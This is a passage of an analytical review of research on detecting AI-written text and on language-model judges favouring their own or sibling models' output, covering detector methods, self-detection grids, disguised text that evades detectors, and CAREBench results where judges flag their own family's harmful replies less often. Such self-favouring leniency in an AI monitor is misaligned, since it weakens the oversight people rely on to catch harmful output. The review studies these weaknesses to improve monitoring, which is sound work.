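| GPT-2 | 0.28 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.84 / 0.54 | 0.27 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.76 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.31 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 0.55 | 0.59 / 0.65 |

When a model scored its own text, AUROC was never below 0.93 and averaged 0.97. The average was 0.81 when the two GPT-2 models scored each other's text, and 0.62 when GPT-Neo and the GPT-2 models scored each other's. In several cases AUROC was well below 0.5, so the scorer tended to rank human articles as more machine-like than generated ones.

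These averages suggest that a model from the same family is a better substitute for the source model than an unrelated one, but individual scores vary a lot. On GPT-2's English articles, the unrelated GPT-Neo scored 0.93, while GPT-2 Medium scored only 0.54. The grid also includes only one related pair, and its largest model has 355 million parameters, far fewer than any current chatbot. It is therefore good evidence that using the source model itself helps detection, but weak evidence about other models in the same family.

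### Fast-DetectGPT and hidden probabilities

DetectGPT is slow because the scoring model has to read every rewrite. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removes the rewrites and compares each token with the alternatives at the same position. Suppose the model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average log-probability of a word drawn from this distribution is 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or −0.90. The most likely word has a log-probability of −0.51, so a passage that continues with it gains 0.39. The least likely word has a log-probability of −2.30, so a passage that continues with it loses 1.40. The detector adds up these gains and losses and divides the total by their standard deviation. Machine-written passages typically scored around 3 and human-written ones close to 0.

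The model only has to read the passage once to produce all the probabilities this calculation needs. On the same set of news articles, the running time fell from about 22 hours to 4 minutes, a factor of 340.

Fast-DetectGPT also depends less on having the source model. Bao and colleagues used GPT-Neo to score text from four other models. DetectGPT's average AUROC fell from 0.95 with the source model to 0.85 with GPT-Neo, while Fast-DetectGPT's fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. So part of the apparent advantage of a matched scorer in 2023 came from the weakness of the detection method.

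A matched scorer is often unavailable. Outsiders can compute a model's probabilities if its weights are public, and OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 returned them, but ChatGPT's did not. When a model's probabilities are hidden, only its developer can run the matched test. Bao and colleagues suggest that developers could offer the score as a service, which would take little extra computation.

Anyone without access to the probabilities of the model that wrote the text needs a stand-in, and an unrelated model can work well. Using the open models GPT-J and GPT-Neo, Fast-DetectGPT reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on ChatGPT's text and 0.91 on GPT-4's, compared with 0.82 and 0.62 for DetectGPT. The drop from ChatGPT to GPT-4 suggests that these stand-ins, now several model generations old, may work less well on text from newer models.

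### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot asked whether a text is machine-written answers in words, without reporting token probabilities. It might still draw on familiarity with its own habits, and the September 2026 grid by Yuan and colleagues is the best test of whether it does.

Their fifteen models fall into three groups by age. Two date from 2023 or early 2024, five from 2024–25 (including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3), and eight from 2026 (including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The prompts matched the topics and styles of 1,000 human texts from an existing benchmark and usually asked for 150 to 300 words of plain prose. Every detector received the same instruction, to label a text "human" or "machine" and explain why. It did not mention that the text might be the detector's own work.

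Text from the 2026 models was harder to detect, so Yuan and colleagues compared each detector's F1 on its own text with its average F1 on text by other models in the same age group. Nine detectors did better on their own text and six did worse. Seven of these differences were statistically significant after a correction for running fifteen tests. Of those seven detectors, four did better on their own text and three did worse.

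This comparison still doesn't account for how easy each model's text is to detect. The second column of figures below, calculated from the published grid, shows how much better or worse the other detectors in the group did on that model's text than on the rest. Subtracting it leaves a rough estimate of the effect of using a model to detect its own text.

| Detector | F1 on own text minus F1 on others' (points) | Same difference for the other detectors | What remains |
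|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | +8.0 | +1.8 | +6.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | +6.2 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | +1.9 | +1.7 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.4 | −1.9 | −3.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | −8.4 | −1.6 | −6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −11.2 | −2.0 | −9.2 |

Only one of the four apparent advantages, MiMo's, is still large after the adjustment. Llama's becomes a disadvantage because Llama 3.3 wrote the easiest text to detect in the study, and the other detectors gained even more from it. The three disadvantages all shrink but remain. The adjustment is crude, since detectors that score close to 100% on everything have little room to differ, and it comes without a significance test. Even so, it makes a general advantage for self-detection look less likely than the original comparison did.

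The list of models that recognize their own text also changes with the choice of comparison. When Yuan and colleagues compared each detector's own text with that of all fourteen other models, MiMo's lead on its own text fell from 8.0 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from doing equally well on both to doing 6.3 points worse on its own. The comparison within age groups is fairer, because the broader one sets a 2026 model's text against older text that is easier to detect.

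Four product lines in the grid have models in both the 2024–25 and 2026 groups, which allows a test across versions of the same family. The newer models were no better at detecting their predecessors' text than text by other models of that period. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 98.9% on GPT-4o's text and 99.0% on the other models' text. Qwen3.6 scored 99.1% on both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly worse on its predecessor's text (88.1% against 90.0%), and so did GLM-5.1 (83.1% against 86.5%).

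The older GLM-4 was better at detecting text by GLM-5.1 than text by the other 2026 models, but apparently because GLM-5.1's text was easier for weak detectors in general, not because GLM-4 recognized its own family. GLM-4 scored 69.0% on GLM-5.1's text and averaged 48.7% on the other models' text. Mixtral, which has no known connection to GLM, showed almost the same jump, from 39.7% to 59.0%.

For choosing a detector, overall ability mattered far more than model family. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best detector of text by all fourteen other models, and GPT-5.5 was the best detector of Gemini's text, so no model was the best detector of its own text.

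One possible reason for the mixed results is that detectors rely on features that all assistants share, which would make their own text no easier to detect. GPT-5.5, for example, correctly flagged its own short essay on the ideal gas law and described it as "highly polished, generic, and evenly structured", which would fit an essay by almost any chatbot. Yuan and colleagues point out, however, that a model's stated reasons may not be the real causes of its verdict. Watermarks, which some developers embed in text as a hidden statistical signal, don't explain the mixed results. Most of the fifteen models had none, and the models with an advantage were not consistently the ones whose developers support watermarking.

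### Smaller studies of self-detection

Yuan and colleagues present their results as a correction to a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues, in which six models generally identified their own text better than other models' text. Five of the six researchers on the new paper also worked on the earlier one. Several other small studies found self-detection in some models, and they show how easily the result can depend on the setup.

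In *AI Content Self-Detection for Transformer-based Large Language Models*, Caiado and Hahsler (2023) had the September 2023 versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude each write 50 essays. They mixed each set with 50 human texts from the BBC's website, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Essays by | ChatGPT detects | Bard detects | Claude detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 83% | 48% | 48% |
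| Bard | 63% | 94% | 63% |
| Claude | 68% | 46% | 45% |

Two of the three models detected their own essays much better than the other models did. Claude detected its own essays no better than chance, and ChatGPT detected them better than Claude did.

However, the self-detection prompt asked whether the text matched the model's own writing pattern. Each model's false positive rate on the human texts is the same in every row, which suggests that Caiado and Hahsler reused the verdicts on those texts when they compared models. If they also reused the question, a model that correctly said another model's essay was not in its own style would have been counted as missing a machine text. The detection rates for other models' text would then be too low, and the advantage for self-detection would be partly an artefact of the question.

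Paraphrasing also changed the models' ranking. When each model paraphrased its own essays, Claude's accuracy at detecting its own text rose from 45% to 83%, and ChatGPT's fell from 83% to 58%. A stable ability to recognize one's own style shouldn't vary that much, though with 100 texts per test, each figure has a margin of error of up to ten points.

*Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (Burger, Talley and Trotter, 2025) repeated the exercise in May and June 2025 with newer models and answers to computer science questions. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each caught nearly all of the machine-written answers, including at least 24 of its own 25. The researchers then told the models to write in a casual style that would not look machine-made. The table shows how many of each set of 25 texts a detector labelled as AI-written.

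| Detector | Disguised GPT-4 | Disguised Claude | Disguised Gemini | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22 | 25 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 21 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

GPT-4 caught 22 of its own 25 disguised texts, but the other two detectors each caught 21 of them, so its high score reflects how poorly the texts were disguised. Gemini's texts were disguised well enough to evade all three detectors, including Gemini.

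The paper's abstract mentions error rates of up to 32% on human text, but the last column shows 88% for GPT-4. GPT-4 labelled 22 of 25 human texts, taken from textbooks, research papers and class materials, as AI-written, and labelled all 25 of Gemini's disguised texts as human. It seems to have sorted the texts by formality.

Even for one model, the kind of text can reverse the result. Leinonen and Denny (2026), in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, asked GPT-4o to estimate how likely it was that an answer came from a language model, using its own answers and those of real students on a programming course. They reported rank differences, which convert directly to AUROC:

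| Task | Plain answer | Told to sound like a student | Told to add typos and slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective essay | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| One-sentence answer | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

On the essays GPT-4o did well, although its own were about five times as long as the students', which may have given them away. On one-sentence answers it rated the students as more machine-like than itself, and adding typos made this much worse. The researchers tested no other detector, so the figures can't show whether GPT-4o was better or worse than a stranger would have been. They do show that a single self-detection score, on a single kind of text, is a poor basis for general claims. (Whether a judge that recognizes its own work also prefers it is a separate question.)

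### One model as forger and detector

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a test in which a model tries to spot text it forged itself. Anthropic took transcripts of its staff using Claude Code, its programming tool, and had each user's manner and each message summarized. A model then expanded the summaries back into full messages. The same model saw the real and forged versions of a transcript and had to estimate which contained the human's words. Anthropic ran the test with four Claude models.

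Anthropic concludes that the ability to spot forgeries rises with a model's general capability, and that the ability to forge is improving more slowly. The card gives the scores only in a bar chart. An unofficial online summary of the card, *Section 7*, lists them as follows:

| Model | Score above chance |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.13 |
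| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.01 |

If the chart plots accuracy minus the 50% expected from guessing, Mythos Preview picked the real transcript about 85% of the time and Haiku 4.5 did no better than guessing.

Because each model judged only its own forgeries, a higher score could come from a better judge or a worse forger. Anthropic's description of the forgeries suggests that better judging explains the higher scores. Mythos Preview used more realistic details, such as typos, long file paths and abrupt commands, while Haiku 4.5 mistook many of the same details for signs of AI writing. So judging probably improved more than forging, though both got better. Having the four models also judge one another's forgeries could confirm this and show whether any of them is especially good at catching its own.

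The grid by Yuan and colleagues uses such a design for ordinary prose, and its results fit Anthropic's conclusion. On text by the 2026 models, the 2024–25 detectors had an average F1 of 49.0%, while the 2026 detectors averaged 90.3%. The 2026 detectors scored 94.9% on text from 2024–25, so their score was less than five points lower on the newer text. But nobody had asked the 2026 models to pass as human, and the disguised texts in the study by Burger and colleagues suggest that detectors can quickly lose their advantage when somebody does.

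### Classifiers trained on examples

A developer trains a classifier by adjusting an existing network's weights on texts labelled "human" or "machine" until the network can tell the two apart. The network learns whatever distinguishes those examples, so its success depends heavily on whether the training set resembles the text it later classifies.

OpenAI built its early detectors by training two sizes of RoBERTa, a model from Facebook, on millions of samples of GPT-2's output. RoBERTa is not in the same family as GPT-2, yet on familiar material like English news the detectors did about as well as DetectGPT or better. On GPT-4's text, Bao and colleagues measured average AUROCs of only 0.57 and 0.56 for the two detectors, compared with 0.89 for the commercial classifier GPTZero. OpenAI had made both the detectors and GPT-4, but sharing a developer did not help once the output had changed.

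A change in the text's subject can reduce a detector's performance similarly. When Mitchell and colleagues ran the two RoBERTa detectors on GPT-3's output, both had an AUROC of 0.92 on news, but only 0.64 and 0.71 on answers to medical research questions, and both failed completely on German news.

Ong and Quek provide the clearest evidence that labelled examples can substitute for a detector from the same family. When DetectGPT scored text with a single model other than the source, its average AUROC was 0.61. They then fed the scores from all the unmatched models into a simple classifier trained on labelled text from the unknown source. This raised the average to 0.94, close to the 0.97 that DetectGPT achieved with the source itself. A few labelled samples of an attacker's output may be nearly as useful as its weights, at least for models this small and when all the machine text comes from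 one of them.

Shared origin can still help a detector when its developer has suitable training examples, as a 2019 study cited by Mitchell and colleagues suggests. Zellers and colleagues built GROVER, a model that writes fake news, and trained detectors on top of several models. The detector built on GROVER was the best at catching GROVER's articles, though this result covers only one model from an early period.

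AUROC also overstates how useful many of these detectors are to schools and publishers, which can tolerate very few false accusations. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tufts, Zhao and Li in which detectors with strong overall scores did much worse when they had to keep false positives low. Bao and colleagues report that Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a false positive rate of 1%, but caught 89% of GPT-4's only at a rate close to 10%. Suppose a school collects 1,000 stories, of which a model wrote 50. At the ChatGPT rates, the detector would catch about 44 of them and wrongly accuse about 10 students. At the GPT-4 rates, it would catch about 45 and wrongly accuse about 95.

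The strongest recent result at a low false positive rate comes from a chatbot, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the grid by Yuan and colleagues. It was 99.9% accurate on GPT-3.5's texts. Every test used the same 1,000 human texts, so it wrongly flagged at most three of them as AI-written. Its accuracy on GPT-5.5's texts implies that it missed at most seven in 1,000, whereas it missed between 110 and 120 of its own.

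## Do models favour what their own family wrote?

A detector may find a flaw and still pass the work because it favours its own family's style. This bias would raise its miss rate on related models' output, however good it is at finding flaws. Researchers have mostly studied the bias by asking language models which of two answers is better, or what mark an answer deserves, so they know much more about skewed rankings than about harmful output that detectors miss.

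### The summary experiments

Earlier studies had noticed that language models rate their own output highly. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* whether models do this because they recognize their own writing. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then read pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model. It had to pick the better summary in one test, which measured self-preference, and the one it had written in another, which measured self-recognition.

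Both scores use the model's confidence, not just its choice. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summary a probability of 0.9 when that summary comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. Its score for the pair is the average, 0.75. A score of 0.5 means no preference. Each pair had to appear in both orders because swapping the summaries reversed GPT-4's answer 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%.

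GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from the GPT models'. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. Better quality explained only part of GPT-4's preference for its own summaries over the other models'. Human annotators also preferred them, choosing them over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, but GPT-4's preference was clearly stronger.

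Recognition was much worse when the models judged one summary at a time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave over 70% confidence that they had written almost any summary, including the human ones, while GPT-4 classified nearly all summaries as not its own, including those it had written.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, to see whether the models would also prefer them more. After 500 examples, both models passed 90% accuracy. Across all the trained and untrained models, the better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Training on articles from one news source had the same effect on articles from another.

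Panickssery and colleagues tried to rule out two other explanations. Training might have made the models write better summaries, which they would be right to prefer. But judges slightly favoured the summaries written before training, giving the later ones an average of 0.46. Training might also have changed both scores regardless of what the models learned, so they trained further copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing lengths, counting vowels or always answering "1". Their scores fell on the same line.

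The second check is weaker than it looks, because when unrelated training moves recognition and preference together, recognition may be causing the preference or something else could be driving both. Training on recognition also made the models more confident generally, which pushes both scores away from 0.5 and stretches the line they form when plotted against each other. Within single pairs of summaries, the link between recognizing a summary and preferring it grew stronger with training for GPT-3.5 (from 0.41 to 0.74 on one set of articles, where 1 is perfect agreement) but weaker for Llama 2 (from 0.73 to 0.58). Panickssery and colleagues accept that the correlation doesn't prove their hypothesis, and say proof would need tools for tracing causes inside a model.

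### Recognition or predictability?

A simpler explanation, proposed by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), is that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. On their account, self-preference is a special case of familiarity, as *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) puts it.

Their measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$ under the judge,

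$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$

Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens in a text. It is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 4 if every token has a probability of 0.25. A model generates tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text has low perplexity when the same model scores it. A judge that rewards low perplexity will therefore favour its own text, even if it cannot identify who wrote it.

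If a judge's recognition of its own text matters, it should favour that text over equally predictable text from other sources. If predictability matters, the judge should also favour text from related models and any human text to which it assigns high probability.

The family preference that Awuni and colleagues found fits the second account, because it shrank by more than half once they adjusted for predictability. The remaining preference was statistically significant and raised an answer's odds of winning by about 12%. This remainder could be a separate family effect, but they measured predictability over only the first 400 characters of each answer, so they may have missed some of the familiarity.

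Another problem with the recognition account is that many models don't seem to recognize their own writing. Żatuchin cites two studies, by Davidson and colleagues (2024) and Bai and colleagues (2025), that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. Yuan and colleagues' grid of fifteen detectors also gave mixed results. These failures don't rule out the recognition account, because a model might react to its own style without being able to report it when asked. But predictability explains more of the evidence from ordinary models. The training experiment is better read as a warning about what could happen if models became good at recognizing their own writing.

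### When the judge's own answer is better

A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. Suppose a strong and a weak model answer some maths problems, and we keep 100 problems that exactly one of them solved. The strong model solved 80 of these and the weak model 20. Each model then judges all 100 pairs, with these invented results:

| Judge | Picks its own answer when that is right | Picks its own answer when that is wrong | Raw win rate for its own answers |
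|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 80 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 84% |
| Weak model | 20 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 36% |

Both models wrongly preferred their own answer on 20% of the problems they had failed, although the strong model looks more biased than the weak one. Some of that 20% may not be self-preference. If an unrelated judge would have picked the same wrong answers 15% of the time, only the other 5 percentage points could be attributed to self-preference.

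On **verifiable tasks** such as maths and code, an answer key or a program can show whether a judge's preference for its own answers is deserved. According to Żatuchin's review, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) found that most of strong judges' self-preference on such tasks was deserved. Guey and Bougault (2026) used a program to check the answers and found no self-preference in four mid-tier models, though their test could have missed an effect smaller than 13 points.

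However, an answer key doesn't separate favouritism from a shared blind spot, because a judge that prefers its own wrong answer may be repeating the mistake that led to that answer.

**Equal-quality pairs** are an alternative for essays and advice, which have no answer key. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 everyday questions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Human experts agreed with this sorting on 79.8% of pairs in a sample chosen to be difficult.

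Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers counted how often the model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer both times when other models had written the pair. For example, LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs and the designated answer in 43.4%, so its bias was 30.7 percentage points.

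The subtraction seems to remove only indecision, although Yang and colleagues say that it removes general tastes, such as a preference for long answers. If each answer in a pair is equally likely to be the designated one, a judge that always sticks to its choice will pick the designated answer half the time, whatever its tastes. A judge that favours bullet points and writes in them will therefore still score as self-preferring.

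A third solution is to use **outside judges**, keeping the answer fixed and changing who judges it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) collected eight models' answers to 620 clinical questions from American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, which were shown without names and in random order. Bias is the average rank an answer got from the seven other models minus the rank its own model gave it. If a model ranks its own answer second and the others rank it fourth on average, the bias is two places.

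Because every judge ranks the same answers, a model doesn't get a bias score just for writing a strong one. But the outside judges can be wrong. A model with unusually good medical judgment would write better answers than the others and also rank them higher than the others do, which would look like bias. Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed their review by physicians, which could show whether this is happening.

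### The results from 2026

Two more studies use crossed designs of this kind. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025) in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a human and the other by one of the five models. The 21,828 choices therefore also show whether each model favoured its own text more than the other models' text. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had twelve models that can read images caption 4,500 photographs and score all the captions. They adjusted the scores for how each judge used the scale and how well each model's captions scored across all the judges.

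| Study | Judges | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 20 models | Own answer against an equally good one | 8 favoured their own, 9 disfavoured it, 3 near zero |
| Żatuchin | 5 models | Model text against human text | Own text gained 1.9 points (not significant) |
| Ansari and colleagues | 8 models | Eight medical answers, ranked | All 8 favoured their own, by 1.22 places on average |
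| Awuni and colleagues | 4 families | Pairs of answers, never the judge's own | All 4 favoured their family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points |
| Koyama and colleagues | 12 models | Image captions, scored singly | All 12 favoured their own |

Ansari and colleagues found an average bias of 1.22 places in rankings of eight answers. An answer that moves up one place beats one more of its seven competitors, which adds about 14 percentage points to its win rate, so their average bias is about 17 points. The average was 6.7 points for Awuni and colleagues and 1.9 for Żatuchin.

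The medical study also shows how misleading raw win rates are for real models. In the table below, the rank each model gets from its own judge is calculated from the model's win rate, and the rank it gets from the other judges is derived from the bias.

| Model | Own judge's rank | Other judges' rank | Bias (places) | Own answer's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
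| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors' answers but showed less bias than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other judges also thought its answers were the best. They ranked its answers at about 2.0, so its bias could not have exceeded about one place, and it came very close to that limit. The two Qwen models usually ranked their own answers below most others, but still higher than the other judges did.

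Much of this bias seems to extend to models from the same family. Ansari and colleagues found that judges from the same family as the model that wrote an answer ranked it 1.27 places higher on average than judges from other families did. They caution that this figure includes models judging their own answers. Combining it with the own-answer average of 1.22 lets us roughly separate the two effects, assuming that both averages give every model equal weight. Let $s$ be how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than judges from other families do, and $t$ the same for its sibling's answer. The family figure is the average of the two, so $(s+t)/2 = 1.27$. The own-answer figure compares each model with seven other judges, including its sibling, so $s - t/7 = 1.22$. Solving these gives $s \approx 1.39$ and $t \approx 1.15$.

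The models apparently favoured a sibling's answer almost as much as their own. A judge recognizing its own work can't easily explain this, and shared style or shared views on medicine explain it better. The finding also fits a clinical study by Philipp and colleagues (2026), cited by Żatuchin. Using physicians' verdicts as a reference, that study found that GPT and Gemma judges favoured their siblings by 6.6 and 11.5 points.

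Human judgments of quality didn't account for the family preference in Awuni and colleagues' data either. For 248 pairs where two human annotators agreed, the researchers added the human verdict to their statistical model as a measure of quality. The coefficient for the family effect barely changed, going from 0.370 to 0.382.

The image captions include a clear example of a judge passing its own mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned a photograph of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most of the other judges scored the caption below their average. Gemini gave it full marks, although its average for its own captions was 0.76 out of 1. This could be favouritism, or Gemini may have misread the photograph the same way both times.

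Koyama and colleagues also found preferences between related models. Among four models built on Qwen, nine of the twelve scores for one another's captions were higher than the adjustments would predict. LLaVA-1.5, an open image model, favoured two of its successors, whose developers had reused parts of it or data that came from its line. However, the study expresses each score relative to the spread between judges, so the results show that a judge stands out from the others but not by how many marks.

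In Yang and colleagues' study, seven of the 20 judges failed a basic competence test. They had to choose between answers that differed by at least 2.5 points in quality, and they were right less than 80% of the time. Four of them were close to guessing. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of almost exactly zero, but only because it hardly ever chose the same answer after a swap. Of the 13 judges that passed, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavoured them by more than 8, and three fell in between. (The paper's breakdown by type of task is hard to reconcile with these totals. One Qwen model has an overall bias of 12.4 points but scores between 33.6 and 54.0 on the three types that make up 86% of the questions.)

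### Why the studies disagree

The most important difference between the studies may be what each counts as zero bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative score in Yang and colleagues' study, at −22.9 points, because it chose its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs that GPT-5 and Gemini had rated as equal. But if other judges would have chosen Claude's answers in only 10% of those pairs, Ansari and colleagues would count Claude's bias as positive, because it chose its own answers more often than the others did. Yang and colleagues didn't compare their judges with one another on the same pairs, so nobody knows how many of the nine negative scores would become positive by that measure.

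The results also depend on the competing text. The five models in Żatuchin's study chose between model-written and human-written text, and all of them strongly preferred the model-written text. Any extra preference for their own text had to show up on top of that shared preference. In the other studies, the competing texts all came from models, so differences between the models' styles could decide the outcome.

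Content may explain why the medical study found such a large effect. The product descriptions in Laurito and colleagues' experiment all drew on the same facts, which left a judge little to agree or disagree with. A clinical answer recommends a treatment, and a model that would recommend that treatment will also approve of it when judging. Żatuchin found a similar contrast in an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), where four models weighed a retrieved passage against one that a model had written from its own knowledge, and the advantage for a judge's own text was 14.8 points. A judge that prefers its own text for this reason is repeating its earlier answer rather than favouring its own writing, and if that answer is wrong, the result is a correlated error.

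Swapping the order of answers also affects the size of the measured family preference. Awuni and colleagues' judges contradicted themselves on 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and each contradiction counts as a tie. On the remaining pairs, the family preference was 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 across all pairs. The larger figure isn't a better estimate, because the remaining pairs are a selected group in which the more consistent judges count for more. But it shows that a study with less consistent judges will tend to report less bias.

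Żatuchin tested models from 2024 or earlier, while Ansari and colleagues tested recent ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Self-preference may have grown between the two sets of models, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show a trend. Żatuchin's null result also doesn't rule out a small effect. Żatuchin calculates that the analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point advantage, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 points.

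Some studies overstate their evidence by treating repeated choices from the same models as independent. An ordinary regression on the individual choices in Żatuchin's data would make the advantage for a model's own text look highly significant. But results varied between pairings of writer and judge by about twice as much as chance in the individual choices would produce, and repeating the same pairings doesn't average this variation away. Żatuchin therefore tested whether the advantage would be as large if each text's "own" judge were assigned at random. Of the 120 possible assignments, 17 produced an advantage at least as large as the true one did, which gives a p-value of 0.14.

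### Judging harmful output

For a detector, any of this matters only if it changes which harmful outputs get flagged. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 prompts about risks to children. Some prompts asked for help manipulating a child, and others came from a young person growing dependent on a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (explicit help with serious harm), and a reply failed if the weighted average was at least 1.7.

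Opus had 70% of the weight, GPT-5.4 had 25% and Gemini had 5%. The researchers chose these weights because the combined result best matched the verdicts of parents and clinicians. But Anthropic's models also had the lowest failure rates, so it is natural to suspect that Opus favoured its own family. Claude Fable 5 failed on 2.3% of prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 on 7.0%, compared with 58.0% for GPT-5.4.

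Krishna-Kumar and colleagues recalculated the failure rates with equal weights, with each judge alone and with Opus removed. They saw no strong pattern of judges favouring their own families. Without Opus on the panel, Opus 4.6 still had relatively few failures and GPT-5.4 had many.

They also ran a regression on 7,489 individual verdicts, adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model's replies failed, and did find some leniency. The coefficient for sharing a family was −0.350, and $e^{-0.35}$ is about 0.70, so a judge's odds of flagging a reply were about 30% lower when the reply came from its own family. If a judge from another family would flag a reply half the time, an equally strict judge from the same family would flag it 41% of the time.

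These two findings are compatible because the differences between the models were much larger than the leniency. After the same adjustments, the odds that a judge would flag a reply were about six times higher for GPT-5.4 than for Opus 4.6. A 30% change in the odds can't reverse that order. The leniency could matter more for a developer that blocks individual replies, since each harmful reply that gets through counts.

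The evidence for leniency is weaker than its p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹ makes it look. The verdicts come from 15 pairings of three judges with five models, and only three of those pairings are within a family. If the judges differ in what they object to, each pairing will have its own bias, which thousands of replies won't average out. A test like Żatuchin's could assign the three judges to the three related models in only six ways, so its p-value could not be lower than 1 in 6. In all three same-family pairings, a model judges its own replies, so the regression gives no information about how a judge treats another model from its family.

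It's also unclear whether the leniency caused missed harm. A judge that flags fewer replies from its own family might be letting harmful ones through or raising fewer false alarms. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had human labels for about a thousand replies, which they used to calibrate and check the panel. With enough labels, comparing how often each judge misses harm in its own family's replies and in others' would answer the question. But the labels are uncertain, since two parents who rated the same reply agreed only 78% of the time.

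The medical rankings can't fill this gap. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but marked them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Terra may mark harshly in general. If a developer blocked every answer below a fixed mark, Terra would block more of its own answers than the other judges would, despite having the second-largest bias in the rankings.

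### Which remedies work?

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce these preferences without replacing the judge. The figures below come from different measures, so they show only whether each remedy helped in its own study.

| Remedy | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Hide the authors' names | Bias of 1.24 places when hidden, 1.15 when shown |
| Give the judge a rubric | Bias of 1.22 places with a rubric, 1.26 without |
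| Compare five qualities separately | Bias 31.5% lower on average |
| Rewrite both answers in one style | Bias lower by a third to a half |
| Average several judges | Bias of 0.15 for a panel of five, 1.08 for GPT-4o alone |

**Hiding names** doesn't help, at least in medicine. Ansari and colleagues showed the same 200 sets of answers with and without their authors' names, and the bias was slightly smaller when the judges could see them. Only Claude Opus 5 changed by a statistically significant amount on its own. Whatever the judges are responding to is in the text. (False labels, and working in the same conversation, raise separate problems.)

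Rubrics made almost no difference to the bias. In the main medical test, the judges marked every answer for accuracy, clinical usefulness, sources, verifiability and completeness before ranking them. They also ranked the answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria, and the bias was practically the same. Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Pombal and colleagues (2026) in which self-preference persisted even when the rubric consisted of objective yes-or-no questions.

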